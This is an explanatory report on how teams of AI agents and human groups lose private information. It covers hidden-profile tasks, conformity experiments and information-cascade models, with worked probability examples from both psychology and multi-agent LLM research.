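# Information sharing and cascades in teams of AI agents and in mixed groups of people and AI

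## What it means for a team to lose information

Research on information sharing in teams is about how groups use facts that their members hold separately to make a joint decision. A team loses information when one member knows a fact that would have changed the team's decision, but the team doesn't take it into account. Psychologists have examined this problem since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus designed an experiment to study it. It now also arises in teams of language-model agents. Each agent is a large language model that a developer has given a role, its own context and the ability to send messages or act.

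### What an agent sees

The context is all the text that the model works from at a given moment: its instructions, the task, the documents it has opened, and the messages it has received. Two agents running on the same model share whatever that model learned in training, but neither can read the other's context. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a multi-agent system as several instances of a model with separate conversation contexts, coordinated by program code.

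*Async multi-agent orchestration* (Chen, 2026) gives a working example in a few dozen lines of code. Three agents (a lead, an engineer and a designer) each have their own instructions, history and inbox. An agent can reach the others only by calling a function that sends a message to named recipients, and anything else it writes stays in its own history. It can therefore record a fact and reason correctly from it at length without changing the other two agents' contexts.

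Developers accept this separation for several reasons. A context can hold only so much text, and a model's answers can get worse as the context fills. In Anthropic's example, a customer-service agent needs one detail from an order history of more than 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a second agent reads the history and passes on 50 to 100 tokens. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) mentions coding agents that open different files because the whole program is too large for any one of them, and robots whose sensors pick up different things.

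Differences in access also leave agents with different facts. An agent that can search only the web will never find what a company has written down only in its internal chat. In the experiments of *Agents that Matter* (2026), each worker has a persona (a description of its speciality) and a list of the tools it may use. Differences in role have a similar effect even when access is equal. An agent that writes tests for a program does not know why another agent wrote the program as it did unless someone explains.

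Dividing work among agents can improve or worsen performance. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with several subordinates beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation, though such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations, and the results relative to a single agent ranged from an 80.8% gain on financial analysis to a 70.0% loss on sequential planning. They point out that a single agent keeps one continuous record, whereas a team must compress what it knows into messages. They add that, besides losing facts, a team has to split a fixed budget of computation among its members.

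### The usual arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the agents are peers in one chat. They take turns speaking, and every message goes into every agent's context. The peers in *Agents that Matter* exchange findings after each round and stop once their agreement exceeds 0.7.

A coordinator with subordinates is more common in practice. *InconLens* (2026) counts it among the most widely used designs, and *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) cites research on one development platform that puts it among the two most frequent. The coordinator splits the task, hands out the parts and assembles the answer. Each subordinate has only its own conversation and the coordinator's messages, so anything one subordinate finds and another needs must pass through the coordinator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an agent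 that finds a flaw in a program's login procedure, which matters to a second agent reviewing the program's overall design. The coordinator has to notice the connection and forward the finding, and after several such handoffs the detail is often lost in summarizing.

Agents can also work in a chain. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) tests a version in which each agent after the first receives only the previous agent's output within a round. If one agent omits a fact, the agents after it can't access that fact until the next round.

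The fourth arrangement is a shared board, which may be a database, a document or a folder of files that all agents read and write. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, set 16 agents to work on one codebase, and Anthropic has since described a team of 1,000 agents with a shared database. A board removes the central bottleneck, but an agent may still fail to write down what it knows, or the agent that needs the entry may fail to read it.

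### A small hidden profile

Suppose three agents in one chat must choose between option A and option B, and every merit counts equally. Option B has five merits, which all three agents know. Option A has eight. All three agents know two of these, and each agent knows two more that the others don't. Information is shared if every member has it before the discussion starts, and private (also called "unshared" or "unique" in the literature) if only one member does.

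Each agent knows of four merits for A and five for B, so it prefers B. Together, the agents know of eight merits for A and five for B, so A is the better choice. This kind of task, in which the shared information favours a wrong option and the pooled private information reveals the right one, is called a hidden profile.

The agents could solve the task if each shared one private merit of A. Each would then hear two new ones, and the count would become six to five for A in all three contexts. But each agent holds nine facts, and nothing marks the two that are private. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested agents on HiddenBench, a benchmark of such tasks. They gave each agent its facts in shuffled order and did not tell it whether the others had the same ones. If each of the three agents mentions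 one fact at random, the chance that all three facts are private is (2/9)³, or about 1%.

Pooling has three steps, and any of them can fail. Disclosure is sharing a private fact at all. Selection is choosing which facts to send when there isn't room for all of them. Use is reasoning correctly from the facts received. The rule for when to stop also matters, because these agents agree on B before they communicate, and a team that stops at 70% agreement would stop at the first opportunity. This is premature consensus, which means agreement reached before the relevant private information has been shared.

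### Four routes to the same wrong vote

A unanimous vote for B is not enough to identify what went wrong. In the case just described, the agents left private facts unsaid, and none of the six private merits of A appear in the transcript. The agents did not influence one another, since each favored B at both the start and the end. An experimenter can check this diagnosis by putting all six merits into the chat. If the vote then moves to A, the failure was in disclosure or selection, but if it stays at B, the agents failed to use the facts.

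Conformity means changing an answer towards others' answers after seeing them. All three agents start at B, so their final agreement is not evidence of conformity. In a different version of the case, the third agent has all thirteen facts, counts eight for A and five for B, and answers A. It then sees two votes for B, with no reasons attached, and switches to B. Its answer changed after it saw the votes while its facts stayed the same, which is evidence of conformity. A control run, in which the same agent answers twice without seeing any votes, shows how often it would have changed its answer anyway.

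An information cascade requires agents to choose one after another, so suppose they now do, each seeing the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. The first two choose B. The third knows of four private merits of A instead of two, so its own count favours A by six to five. If it has good reason to think each predecessor is as well informed as itself, the two choices for B outweigh its own opinion, and it should choose B. A fourth agent in the same position would reason the same way. From then on, each new agent rationally ignores its private information, so later choices add nothing to what the first two revealed. Economists formalised this condition in the 1990s.

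An agent in a cascade may look exactly like one that conforms for the sake of agreement. The experimenter can tell them apart by saying that a coin toss produced the first two choices. An agent that had treated those choices as evidence should return to A, while one that goes along regardless will stay at B. Whether following the others is rational also depends on what the third agent believes about them. If it knew that the first two had chosen B largely because of the same five merits it had already counted, it should give their agreement much less weight. Herding is the looser term for many decision-makers converging because they see one another's choices, whether or not a strict cascade has formed.

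Agents who share only their choices can fail to pass on evidence even when they all agree. Shi and colleagues prove this for two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who take turns announcing which of two actions looks better. In their three-round example, each action starts with a 50% chance of being right. Alice's first clue moves that chance up or down by 20 percentage points. Bob's clue, which is informative only in combination with hers, moves it by 15, and Alice's second clue, which depends on the other two, moves it by 10. Alice announces the action that her first clue favours, which has a 70% chance of being right. Bob's clue changes that to 85% or 55%, but her action still looks better either way, so he announces the same one. Alice therefore learns nothing from his announcement and repeats her own. In a quarter of cases, the three clues together favour the other action, so the pair makes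 the wrong choice even though neither has made a reasoning error. If Bob had announced his probability instead, Alice could have worked out his clue.

In correlated error, agents that have no contact with each other make the same mistake because they share a model or an input. For example, the three agents could each have all thirteen facts, work separately, and still all answer B because their shared model misjudges several merits of A. The test is whether separated agents give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company gave the same wrong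 answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with a usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The comparison probably overstates the gap somewhat, because the human range comes from other research and an unforeseeable upset makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, three matching votes from such models are much weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

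The original team also begins with a correlated error. All three agents prefer B before they speak because they have seen the same five merits of B. The missing facts would correct this error because it comes from a shared input. An error that comes from a shared model remains even when every agent has every fact.

### Three scores

Experiments on hidden profiles compare accuracy before discussion, when each member answers from its own facts, with accuracy after discussion. They compare both with the full-information baseline, which is the accuracy of one person or model given all the facts from the start.

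Suppose a team scores 5% before discussion and 30% after it, while one member given all the information scores 80%. Discussion has raised the score by 25 points, but the team still falls 50 points short of the fully informed member. The remaining 20 points reflect how hard the task is even with all the information. Without the 80% baseline, the 30% score could as easily mean that the problem was too hard for the model. The score before discussion is needed to avoid the opposite mistake, which is to credit pooling for a good result when members could already find the right answer on their own.

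How well a team appears to do can depend on the scoring rule. If one agent in the three-agent example discloses both of its private facts and the others disclose none, the other two then have six facts for A and five for B, so they switch to A. The agent that disclosed has learned nothing new and stays at B. The team scores 67% on the share of members who are right, but its majority vote is correct.

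A team can score higher than the single-agent baseline. On three tasks, Li and colleagues found that a single GPT-4.1 agent with all the facts scored 73.3%, while teams of GPT-4.1 agents scored 96.7% when every agent had to state all its facts before discussion. The single agent answers without hearing anyone else's reasoning, and discussion may correct mistakes it would miss. A team whose members all have every fact before they talk is therefore a fairer upper benchmark, though experimenters measure it less often. The cause of a gap between baseline and team is also unclear from the scores alone. Unshared facts and conformity can produce the same gap, and researchers can distinguish them only by using transcripts or answers collected before and after the votes appear.

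Such tasks are also limited in what they can represent. The baseline exists only when all the facts fit into one context, and in those cases a developer could often do without the team. When developers need a team because the material does not fit, nobody can run the comparison directly.

The rest of this report starts with research on people, because the experiments on AI borrow their designs from two older lines of work, one on conformity and cascades and the other on hidden profiles. It then covers mixed groups, first those in which an AI system facilitates the discussion and then those in which it takes part as a member. It ends with teams made up only of AI agents, covering how they discuss and conform, how large populations of them herd, how well they do on hidden-profile tasks, which step of pooling information fails, and which designs fix that failure and what drawbacks those designs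 have.

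## Conformity and information cascades among people, 1951 to 2006

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, published his first experiments on group pressure in 1951. He wanted to know how often people would give up a correct answer because everyone else in the room gave a wrong one. In the early 1990s, economists asked when a person who cares only about being right should ignore private information and copy other people. Psychologists therefore tend to treat following others as a lapse, whereas in the economists' models each follower reasons correctly, even when the group ends up wrong.

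### Asch's lines

In the procedure Asch (1955) describes in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seven to nine male students sat in a classroom while the experimenter showed them one card with a single vertical line and another with three. Each student said aloud which of the three lines matched the single line. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and those working for him all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 comparisons. The remaining student sat next to last, so he heard all but one of the others before he answered. The task was easy, since the wrong lines differed from the single line by at least three quarters of an inch, and people judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

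With the majority against them, 123 students gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the critical comparisons. The full table in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) shows that 29 students never went along with the majority, six did so all 12 times, and the median was three errors. Most answers were still correct, which Asch took as evidence that the lines influenced the students more than the group did.

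Subjects made errors on 3.6% of comparisons when they faced one opponent, 13.6% when they faced two and 31.8% when they faced three. Larger majorities, of up to 15, added little. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much greater effect. When one other person in the room answered correctly, the subject made only a quarter as many errors. In one version the ally chose a line that was further off than the majority's, and the subjects' errors still fell to 9%. When an ally supported the subject for six comparisons and then joined the majority, errors rose to about the level of subjects who had never had an ally.

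The mistaken ally may have reduced conformity because dissenting alone is embarrassing, and having any other dissenter, even a mistaken one, removes the embarrassment. The ally's disagreement may also have suggested that people in the room could misjudge lines, which would make the majority's answer weaker evidence. The subjects' own accounts give some support to both explanations. In interviews afterwards, some said they had concluded that they were wrong and the others right, while others said they had yielded to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results.

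Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard gave these two motives the names that psychologists still use. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations. Informational influence is taking what others say as evidence about the world. One way to separate them is to hide the subject's answer from the group, which removes much of the reason to please others without changing the evidence. Asch did this with 14 students, who heard the majority but wrote down their own answers. Errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the usual rate. He did not consider this a clean test, because all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's.

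Deutsch and Gerard reported a fuller test in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). They gave 101 students two series of comparisons in which the majority answered wrongly 24 times. Students who sat face to face with the majority made an average of 7.08 errors in its direction, while those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons made 5.92. Most of the effect therefore remained when nobody could see the students. Some of them had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so the gap would probably have been wider if the anonymity had been more convincing.

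Two other conditions in the same experiment bear more directly on teams. In one, the partitioned students were told that they were a group and that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Their errors doubled, to 12.47, even though every wrong answer counted against the group, and seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obliged to the others. In another, students wrote down their own answer before they saw anyone else's. Face-to-face errors fell from 7.08 to between 1.67 and 2.52, depending on whether students had to sign the sheet and hand it in. Students who wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after each comparison yielded more often than those who left a permanent record, but less often than those who wrote nothing.

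The exact rates of conformity depend on time and place. Macmillan's *14.2 Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*, a textbook chapter, reports some decline in North America after the 1950s and some variation between cultures, but considerable conformity in every setting. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* cites a 1980 British replication by Perrin and Spencer that found almost no conformity. "About a third" is therefore a poor estimate for other groups, or for the language models that researchers have since put through similar tests. Comparisons between conditions, such as with and without an ally, are a better guide to the causes of conformity.

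Asch's task also involved no private information. Everyone in the room looked at the same lines, so when the subject yielded, the group lost a second opinion on that evidence but no new facts. The economists' models instead assume that people have different evidence.

### How a queue stops learning

Abhijit Banerjee published one such model in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another the same year. The second is simpler to work through. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review by that model's three originators and a fourth author, presents its simplest form.

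The world is in one of two states, A or B, which are equally likely at the outset. People choose A or B one at a time, and each wants only to match the true state. Before choosing, each person receives a private signal that points to the true state with probability p, where p is more than one half. The signals are independent of one another once the state is fixed. Everyone can see all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

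The signals are equally strong, so one for A cancels one for B, and only the difference between the two counts matters. If A leads by k signals, the odds in favour of A are (p/(1−p))^k, where p is the probability that a signal is correct. With p = 0.7, a lead of one gives odds of 7 to 3, or a 70% probability that A is correct. A lead of two gives 49 to 9, or about 84.5%.

The first person has only their own signal and follows it, so the second person can infer that signal from the choice. The second person makes the same choice if their own signal agrees, but if it disagrees, the two signals cancel and the odds are even. If people follow their own signal when the odds are even, the second choice also reveals the second person's signal exactly.

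Now suppose that both have chosen A, and the third person gets a signal for B. The third person knows of two signals for A and one for B, which leaves A ahead by one and 70% likely, so they should choose A. They would also have chosen A with a signal for A, so the fourth person learns nothing from their choice. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. This is called an information cascade. The hundredth person may see 99 choices for A, but only the first two provide any evidence.

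If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel and the third is in the same position as the first. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule for ties and states the condition generally. A person follows their private signal as long as it is at least as accurate as the belief anyone could form from the public record. Once the public belief is more accurate than a single signal, people's choices stop adding private information to the record.

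The chance that the cascade is right follows from looking at people in pairs. Both members of a pair have correct signals with probability p², and both have wrong ones with probability (1−p)². In the remaining cases they split and the next pair starts again. Since a split favours neither side, the eventual cascade is correct with probability

p² / (p² + (1−p)²).

For p = 0.7 that is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that the first pair splits is 42%, and the chance that five pairs in a row split is about 1.3%, so a cascade is almost certain to have started after ten people.

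A longer queue improves accuracy only a little. The third person is right 78.4% of the time, and later people do slightly better, but the figure never rises above 84.5%, even in a queue of a million. When people instead vote at the same time, each using only a private signal, the majority is right 83.7% of the time with five voters, 87.4% with seven and about 92% with 11. Seven independent voters are therefore more accurate than an endless queue. With weak signals (p = 0.51), the cascade is right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

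The figure depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, an undecided person tosses a coin. The second person's choice is then a less reliable guide to their signal, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 0.75 at p = 0.7 instead of 0.845. The third person still does best to follow the first two when their choices match.

Everyone in the queue chooses sensibly, given what they know. The loss arises because later people see only each person's choice, not the signal behind it, and nobody has a reason to take this into account when choosing. If the third person in the example had followed their signal and chosen B, they would have been more likely to be wrong, but everyone behind them would have learned what that signal was.

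Giving the first person slightly better information can make the group less accurate. Suppose that the first person's signal is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and all of them know this. The second person then has reason to copy the first even when their own signal disagrees. The cascade starts one step earlier, and the whole queue is right 71% of the time instead of 84.5%. A public announcement of the same quality, made before the first person chooses, has the same effect. The order of speaking therefore matters, and some institutions have set it with this in mind. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts, including those of the US Navy, still vote in a similar order.

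### Why cascades break

A long cascade can rest on a lead of only two signals. Suppose that a thousand people have chosen A, and someone then publishes a single new signal for B, no more accurate than anyone's private one. A's lead falls to one signal. The next person with a private signal for B now faces even odds and follows that signal, which reveals it to others. The thousand earlier choices don't prevent this, because nearly all of them were copies. Economists call cascades fragile for this reason.

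A well-informed newcomer can have the same effect. A signal that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1, which outweigh the odds of about 5.4 to 1 from the public record. The newcomer therefore follows the signal, and others learn from the choice if they know how accurate the signal is.

A small piece of news can overturn an information cascade, but it should not overturn normative conformity, in which people go along with a group to avoid disapproval, because it does not change what the others expect. Asch's subjects had clear contrary evidence in front of them throughout, and some still went along with the group when the lines differed by seven inches.

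### When more than the choice is visible

The cascade forms because a choice between two options reveals very little of what someone knows. If people could see every earlier signal, the evidence would accumulate, and by the law of large numbers later members of the queue would become almost certain of the truth. They would also all end up making the same choice, so uniform behaviour is not evidence that a group has lost information.

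Showing only some of the reasons behind earlier choices is a much weaker remedy. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a version in which each person sees all the earlier choices and the private signal of the person immediately ahead. This improves decisions because it amounts to having a somewhat better signal of one's own. But once enough choices point one way, they outweigh both signals together, and a wrong cascade can still last forever. People who talk about their decisions are often in this position, since they pass on a reason or two and leave out what they heard from others.

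People can settle on the worse option even when they see how earlier choices turned out, because they see an option's results only if someone chooses it. Suppose that option a pays either 1 or −1, and option b pays either 2 or −2. If early signals favour a, and a turns out to pay 1, everyone may keep choosing a without anyone ever trying b, which might have paid 2.

Finer-grained choices can help more, because they reveal more about the chooser's belief. Suppose that people state how likely A is on a continuous scale, and do best when they state what they believe. With p = 0.7, the first person says 70% or 30%. If the first says 70%, the second says 84.5% or 50%, and so on. Anyone can work out the signal behind each number, so no cascade forms. The two ideal reasoners in Shi and colleagues' proof got stuck because they lacked such a scale and could announce only which action looked better.

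A few extra options may not be enough, though. The review gives an example in which people choose a number between 0 and 1 and lose more the further they are from the truth, which is either 0 or 1. With p = 0.7 and a third option at one half, the first person's best choice is one half whatever the signal says, because the two extremes are too risky. That choice reveals nothing about the signal, so the people later in the queue learn nothing from it. With five options, the first person picks 0.75 or 0.25, which reveals the signal, and the typical long-run error drops from 0.5 to under 0.2. When signals are very weak, at p = 0.51, even 49 options do no better than three.

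Banerjee's model shows that a continuous scale can fail too. The right answer is one point on a line, and anyone who misses it, even slightly, gets nothing. Someone who suspects that an earlier person has found the point gains nothing by choosing a spot nearby, so it makes sense to copy that person's choice exactly. As a result, everyone can end up choosing the same wrong point.

The strict result also requires a limit on how strong a private signal can be. If people occasionally receive arbitrarily strong evidence, someone will eventually have enough to outweigh the record of earlier choices, and the people in the queue will eventually settle on the truth. This may matter little in practice, because learning can be so slow that an observer could not distinguish it from no learning at all.

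### The laboratory test

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. They used two urns, one with two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other with one "a" and two "b"s. The experimenters picked an urn at random without revealing which. Six students took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and announcing a guess about the urn. Correct guesses earned money. Each draw served as a private signal that was right two thirds of the time, and each announced guess was a visible action. In 56 rounds, earlier guesses made it rational to ignore a contrary draw, and cascades formed in 41 of those rounds.

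The predicted cascade did not form in the other 15 rounds. Later experiments made such failures the basis of the main objection to the theory, which is that people give their own signals too much weight. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that the average participant went against a private signal only when the odds that it was misleading were better than 2 to 1. Someone who only wanted to be right would do so at any odds better than even. In Anderson and Holt's design, a student who has seen two matching guesses and draws the opposite ball faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, the average participant's threshold, or slightly less if earlier students sometimes guess carelessly.

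Jacob Goeree and colleagues ran much longer queues in 2007 and saw cascades collapse and form again many times. Cascades switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. In the model, stubbornness should help because a person who sticks with a private signal reveals it to people later in the queue. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even slight overconfidence in the second person improves the decisions of everyone from the third onwards, although the stubborn person is wrong more often as a result.

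The objection succeeds against the prediction that a cascade, once started, lasts for ever, but it does less against the underlying problem. Later choices still carry less information than the signals behind them, and a queue that keeps correcting itself can spend many turns on the wrong answer. People other than students also copy. The review cites a field experiment in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices against their own signals, and patients waiting for a transplant who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them had done so.

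Asch's subjects went along with the group against the evidence of their eyes, while participants in the urn experiments stuck with their own draw even though it was weak evidence. This difference is probably partly due to what they knew about how others had reached their answers. In Asch's experiments, seven people appeared to have judged the same lines independently, so their agreement looked like strong evidence. Urn participants knew that each predecessor had seen only one ball and might have ignored it. They were also paid for being right and had less reason to fear looking foolish.

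### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

The queue experiments are small, and each has a right answer. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published a much larger study, known as Music Lab, on a matter of taste. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to unfamiliar songs and download those they liked. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the design with AI agents and reanalysed the human data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026).

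The same 48 songs appeared in several separate copies of the site, which the researchers called worlds. In each of two experiments, visitors to eight of the worlds saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Visitors to a ninth saw no counts, so their downloads measured each song's own appeal. The first experiment displayed the songs in a grid in random order. The second listed them by number of downloads, which made the most downloaded songs more prominent.

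The parallel worlds helped distinguish the effect of a song's appeal from that of an early lead, because in a single market nobody can tell which of the two made a song a hit. Where visitors could see the download counts, downloads were more unequal and the winners differed more from world to world, which would not happen if appeal alone determined success. Both effects were stronger when the site ranked the songs. Appeal still had some influence, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could have almost any result.

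This is herding, but not clearly a cascade in the strict sense. Visitors could listen to a song before deciding whether to download it, so they could pass over a popular song they disliked. But they tried only about four songs on average, and the download counts could steer them towards particular ones. A good song with few downloads could fail because hardly anyone played it. The counts therefore affected which songs people formed a private judgement about. The queue model leaves this out, because everyone in it has a signal from the start.

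Later work found that the songs' popularity partly corrected itself over time. Salganik and Watts reported in 2008 that appealing songs could eventually recover from a poor position. In 2022, Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the original data. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the songs' ranking in the world without download counts. The later downloads matched that ranking more closely. This could not happen in a strict cascade, where later choices add no new judgements.

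Early accidents could still affect later downloads despite the closer match. Hashemi and colleagues compared how well the first 30 visitors' choices and the songs' appeal in the independent world predicted the downloads of everyone who came later to each human world. Appeal was the better predictor when the songs were in random order, but the first 30 visitors' choices were better when the site ranked the songs by popularity.

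## Hidden profiles in human groups, 1985 to 2012

Committee members can ask each other for the reasons behind their choices, whereas people in the urn experiments could only see the choices. Before 1985, psychologists had reason to think that discussion would make up for what each member didn't know. Burnstein and Vinokur (1977) had argued that people change their minds in a discussion mainly when they hear arguments that are new to them. A private fact is new to everyone but its holder, so it should have more effect than a fact that everyone already knows. Burnstein and Vinokur worked mostly on cases where the private arguments favoured the side that was already ahead. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested what happens when they favour the other side.

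### Choosing a student president

Groups of four students at Miami University discussed three imaginary candidates for student body president and chose one. Each candidate's profile had 16 items, such as grades, hobbies and opinions on dormitory visiting hours. Other students had rated the items beforehand, and by those ratings candidate A was the best. In some groups every member read the full profiles. In others each member read a selection that made candidate B look best, although the four selections together contained every item.

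| Candidate | Full profile (positive / neutral / negative) | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 4 |
| B | 4 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 1 |
| C | 4 / 8 / 4 | 1 / 8 / 1 |

Each of the four students knew a different two of A's eight merits, but they all knew all of A's faults. They also all knew B's merits, but each of B's faults was known to only one student. The experimenters warned the students that others in the group might have facts they lacked. They collected the descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to work from memory.

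When members saw full profiles, 15 of 18 groups chose A. When they saw the selections in the table, only 5 of 21 groups chose A, and 15 chose B. Support for B rose during the discussion from 61% of members to 75%. It should have fallen if the members had pooled their facts.

Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help. They set up further groups in which two members' facts favoured B and the other two members' facts favoured C. Only two of the 17 groups that reached a decision chose A. Including the groups that leaned towards B, seven of 38 decisions (18%) were correct, compared with 83% for the fully informed groups. In all seven, at least two members happened to prefer A from the start. Across the whole experiment, 52 of 56 groups chose a candidate who began with at least as many supporters as any rival, so a vote without discussion would have given nearly the same results.

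Stasser and Titus inferred what the groups had talked about from what members could write down from memory before and after the discussion. In the groups with divided facts, members remembered more of the winner's merits afterwards, although most members had already known them. They did not remember significantly more of the winner's faults, which were mostly private. Most likely nobody mentioned the faults, but members may also have heard them and paid little attention.

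### Why shared facts come up more often

Stasser and Titus proposed that two biases affect what people say in a discussion. People tend to recall and argue for facts that support the option they already prefer. A fact is also more likely to come up when more people know it, and this would happen even if nobody had a preference. Suppose that each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. If n people know the fact, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the fact comes up with probability

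1 − (1 − p)^n.

In a group of four with p = 0.3, a shared fact comes up 76% of the time and a private one 30% of the time. In the student-president task, an average discussion would therefore include about 2.4 of A's eight merits and three of its four faults, but three of B's four merits and only 1.2 of its faults. Members who relied on what they heard would find more against A than for it, even if nobody had hidden anything or argued for a favourite. A larger group would make the imbalance worse. With eight members who all know the shared facts, each shared fact comes up 94% of the time, but a private fact still comes up only 30%.

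Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, used the same formula to estimate how much of the failure came from poor memory. They repeated the student-president task with money at stake and replaced the descriptions with ready-made ratings. Each merit of the chosen candidate earned every member a dollar, and each fault cost 50 cents. Only two of 18 groups chose the best candidate. Members could recall about a third of what they had read, but according to the formula they needed to recall 58% to have an even chance. When the same students kept their information sheets during the discussion, all 12 groups chose correctly. The rounds with sheets always came last, so practice may have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

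A second experiment reduced the load to seven items per candidate. Members then recalled 85% of their facts correctly, and the formula predicted that 78% of groups would succeed, but only 14 of 40 did. Lightle and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to facts that members remembered wrongly, which made up about 13% of the total. When someone misremembered a shared fact, the group corrected the mistake in 124 of 141 cases, because the others had read the fact too. Nobody could correct a mistake about a private fact, and the private facts were the ones that favoured the best candidate. Lightle and colleagues estimated that groups would have succeeded about 67% of the time if they had corrected private facts as often as shared ones.

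These mistakes also suggest a less discouraging reason why groups talk so much about what everyone knows, which is that people sometimes remember a shared fact differently and need to work out which version is correct.

The preference for shared facts extends beyond students. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons let senior business executives search for their own information about job candidates, so the executives' searches determined which facts were shared and which were private. The executives still mentioned shared facts more than private ones, but the processes behind this seemed to differ from those in the laboratory, so the formula may not explain what people do at work.

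### Preferences formed too early

People may still make the wrong choice after all the facts have been shared. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (2003), Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, asked for a preference, and then had them read the record of an invented discussion that included every fact. Hardly anyone with misleading initial information found the right candidate. Participants rated facts that supported their first choice as higher quality than facts that contradicted it.

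Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, removed the group discussion. Participants chose among three candidates for a professorship using plain lists of facts. Sixteen people read one list, stated a preference and then received the other two lists, and 25% of them chose correctly. Another 18 received all three lists at once and made only a final choice, and 78% of them chose correctly. Everyone had the same facts before the final decision. The main difference was that the first 16 had already committed to an answer, although the researchers had also labelled their first list "your information", which may have made them value it more.

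This can happen without self-deception. People may check a fact more closely when it contradicts what they believe, and closer checking reveals more weaknesses. The private facts in a hidden profile contradict nearly everyone's first preference, so people scrutinize them the most.

Faulmüller and colleagues also ran real groups of three on the same task, and only one of 15 found the right candidate. They then asked how groups would do if early preferences were the only obstacle. Suppose every member hears every fact, and each then has a 25% chance of recognising the right answer. If the group follows the majority, it will be right with probability

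3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16.

Even if groups shared all their information and a single correct member could always persuade the other two, only 58% of groups (1 − 0.75³) would choose correctly. The real groups' 7% was well below that, but it did not differ significantly from the 16% predicted by majority rule.

In the study by Lightle and colleagues, by contrast, every group that kept its sheets succeeded, although each member had stated a preference first. The results probably differed because the German participants had to decide for themselves how much each trait mattered in a professor. The American students had ready-made ratings and a formula for adding them up, which left little room for a preference to affect the result.

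### Confirmation and competition

Another explanation is that shared facts seem more credible because other people can confirm them. If one member says that a candidate has good references and another says "yes, I read that too", the listeners have two witnesses, whereas no one else in the group can confirm a fact that only one member holds. In *Mutual Enhancement*, Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman found in three experiments that members judged one another more favourably for mentioning shared information. This gives people a social reason to keep repeating what everyone knows.

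In that research, shared facts also tended to support what members already preferred, so it is hard to tell whether sharing or prior preference made the difference. Faulmüller and colleagues separated the two in another experiment. Participants whose own facts favoured candidate C read a discussion in which two imaginary colleagues confirmed facts that mostly favoured B. If confirmation were the stronger influence, participants should have switched to B, but only 19% did, while 58% stayed with C. In a second condition, the confirmed facts supported participants' first choice, and 58% again kept it. Confirmation therefore had no visible effect on whether people changed their minds, though with about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

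*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to people not allowing for having heard the same fact several times, even when the repetition confirms nothing. In the experiment with plain lists, however, repetition by itself seems to have done little harm. The shared facts appeared on all three lists, and people who received all three lists together did almost as well as those who saw each fact once (78% compared with 87%).

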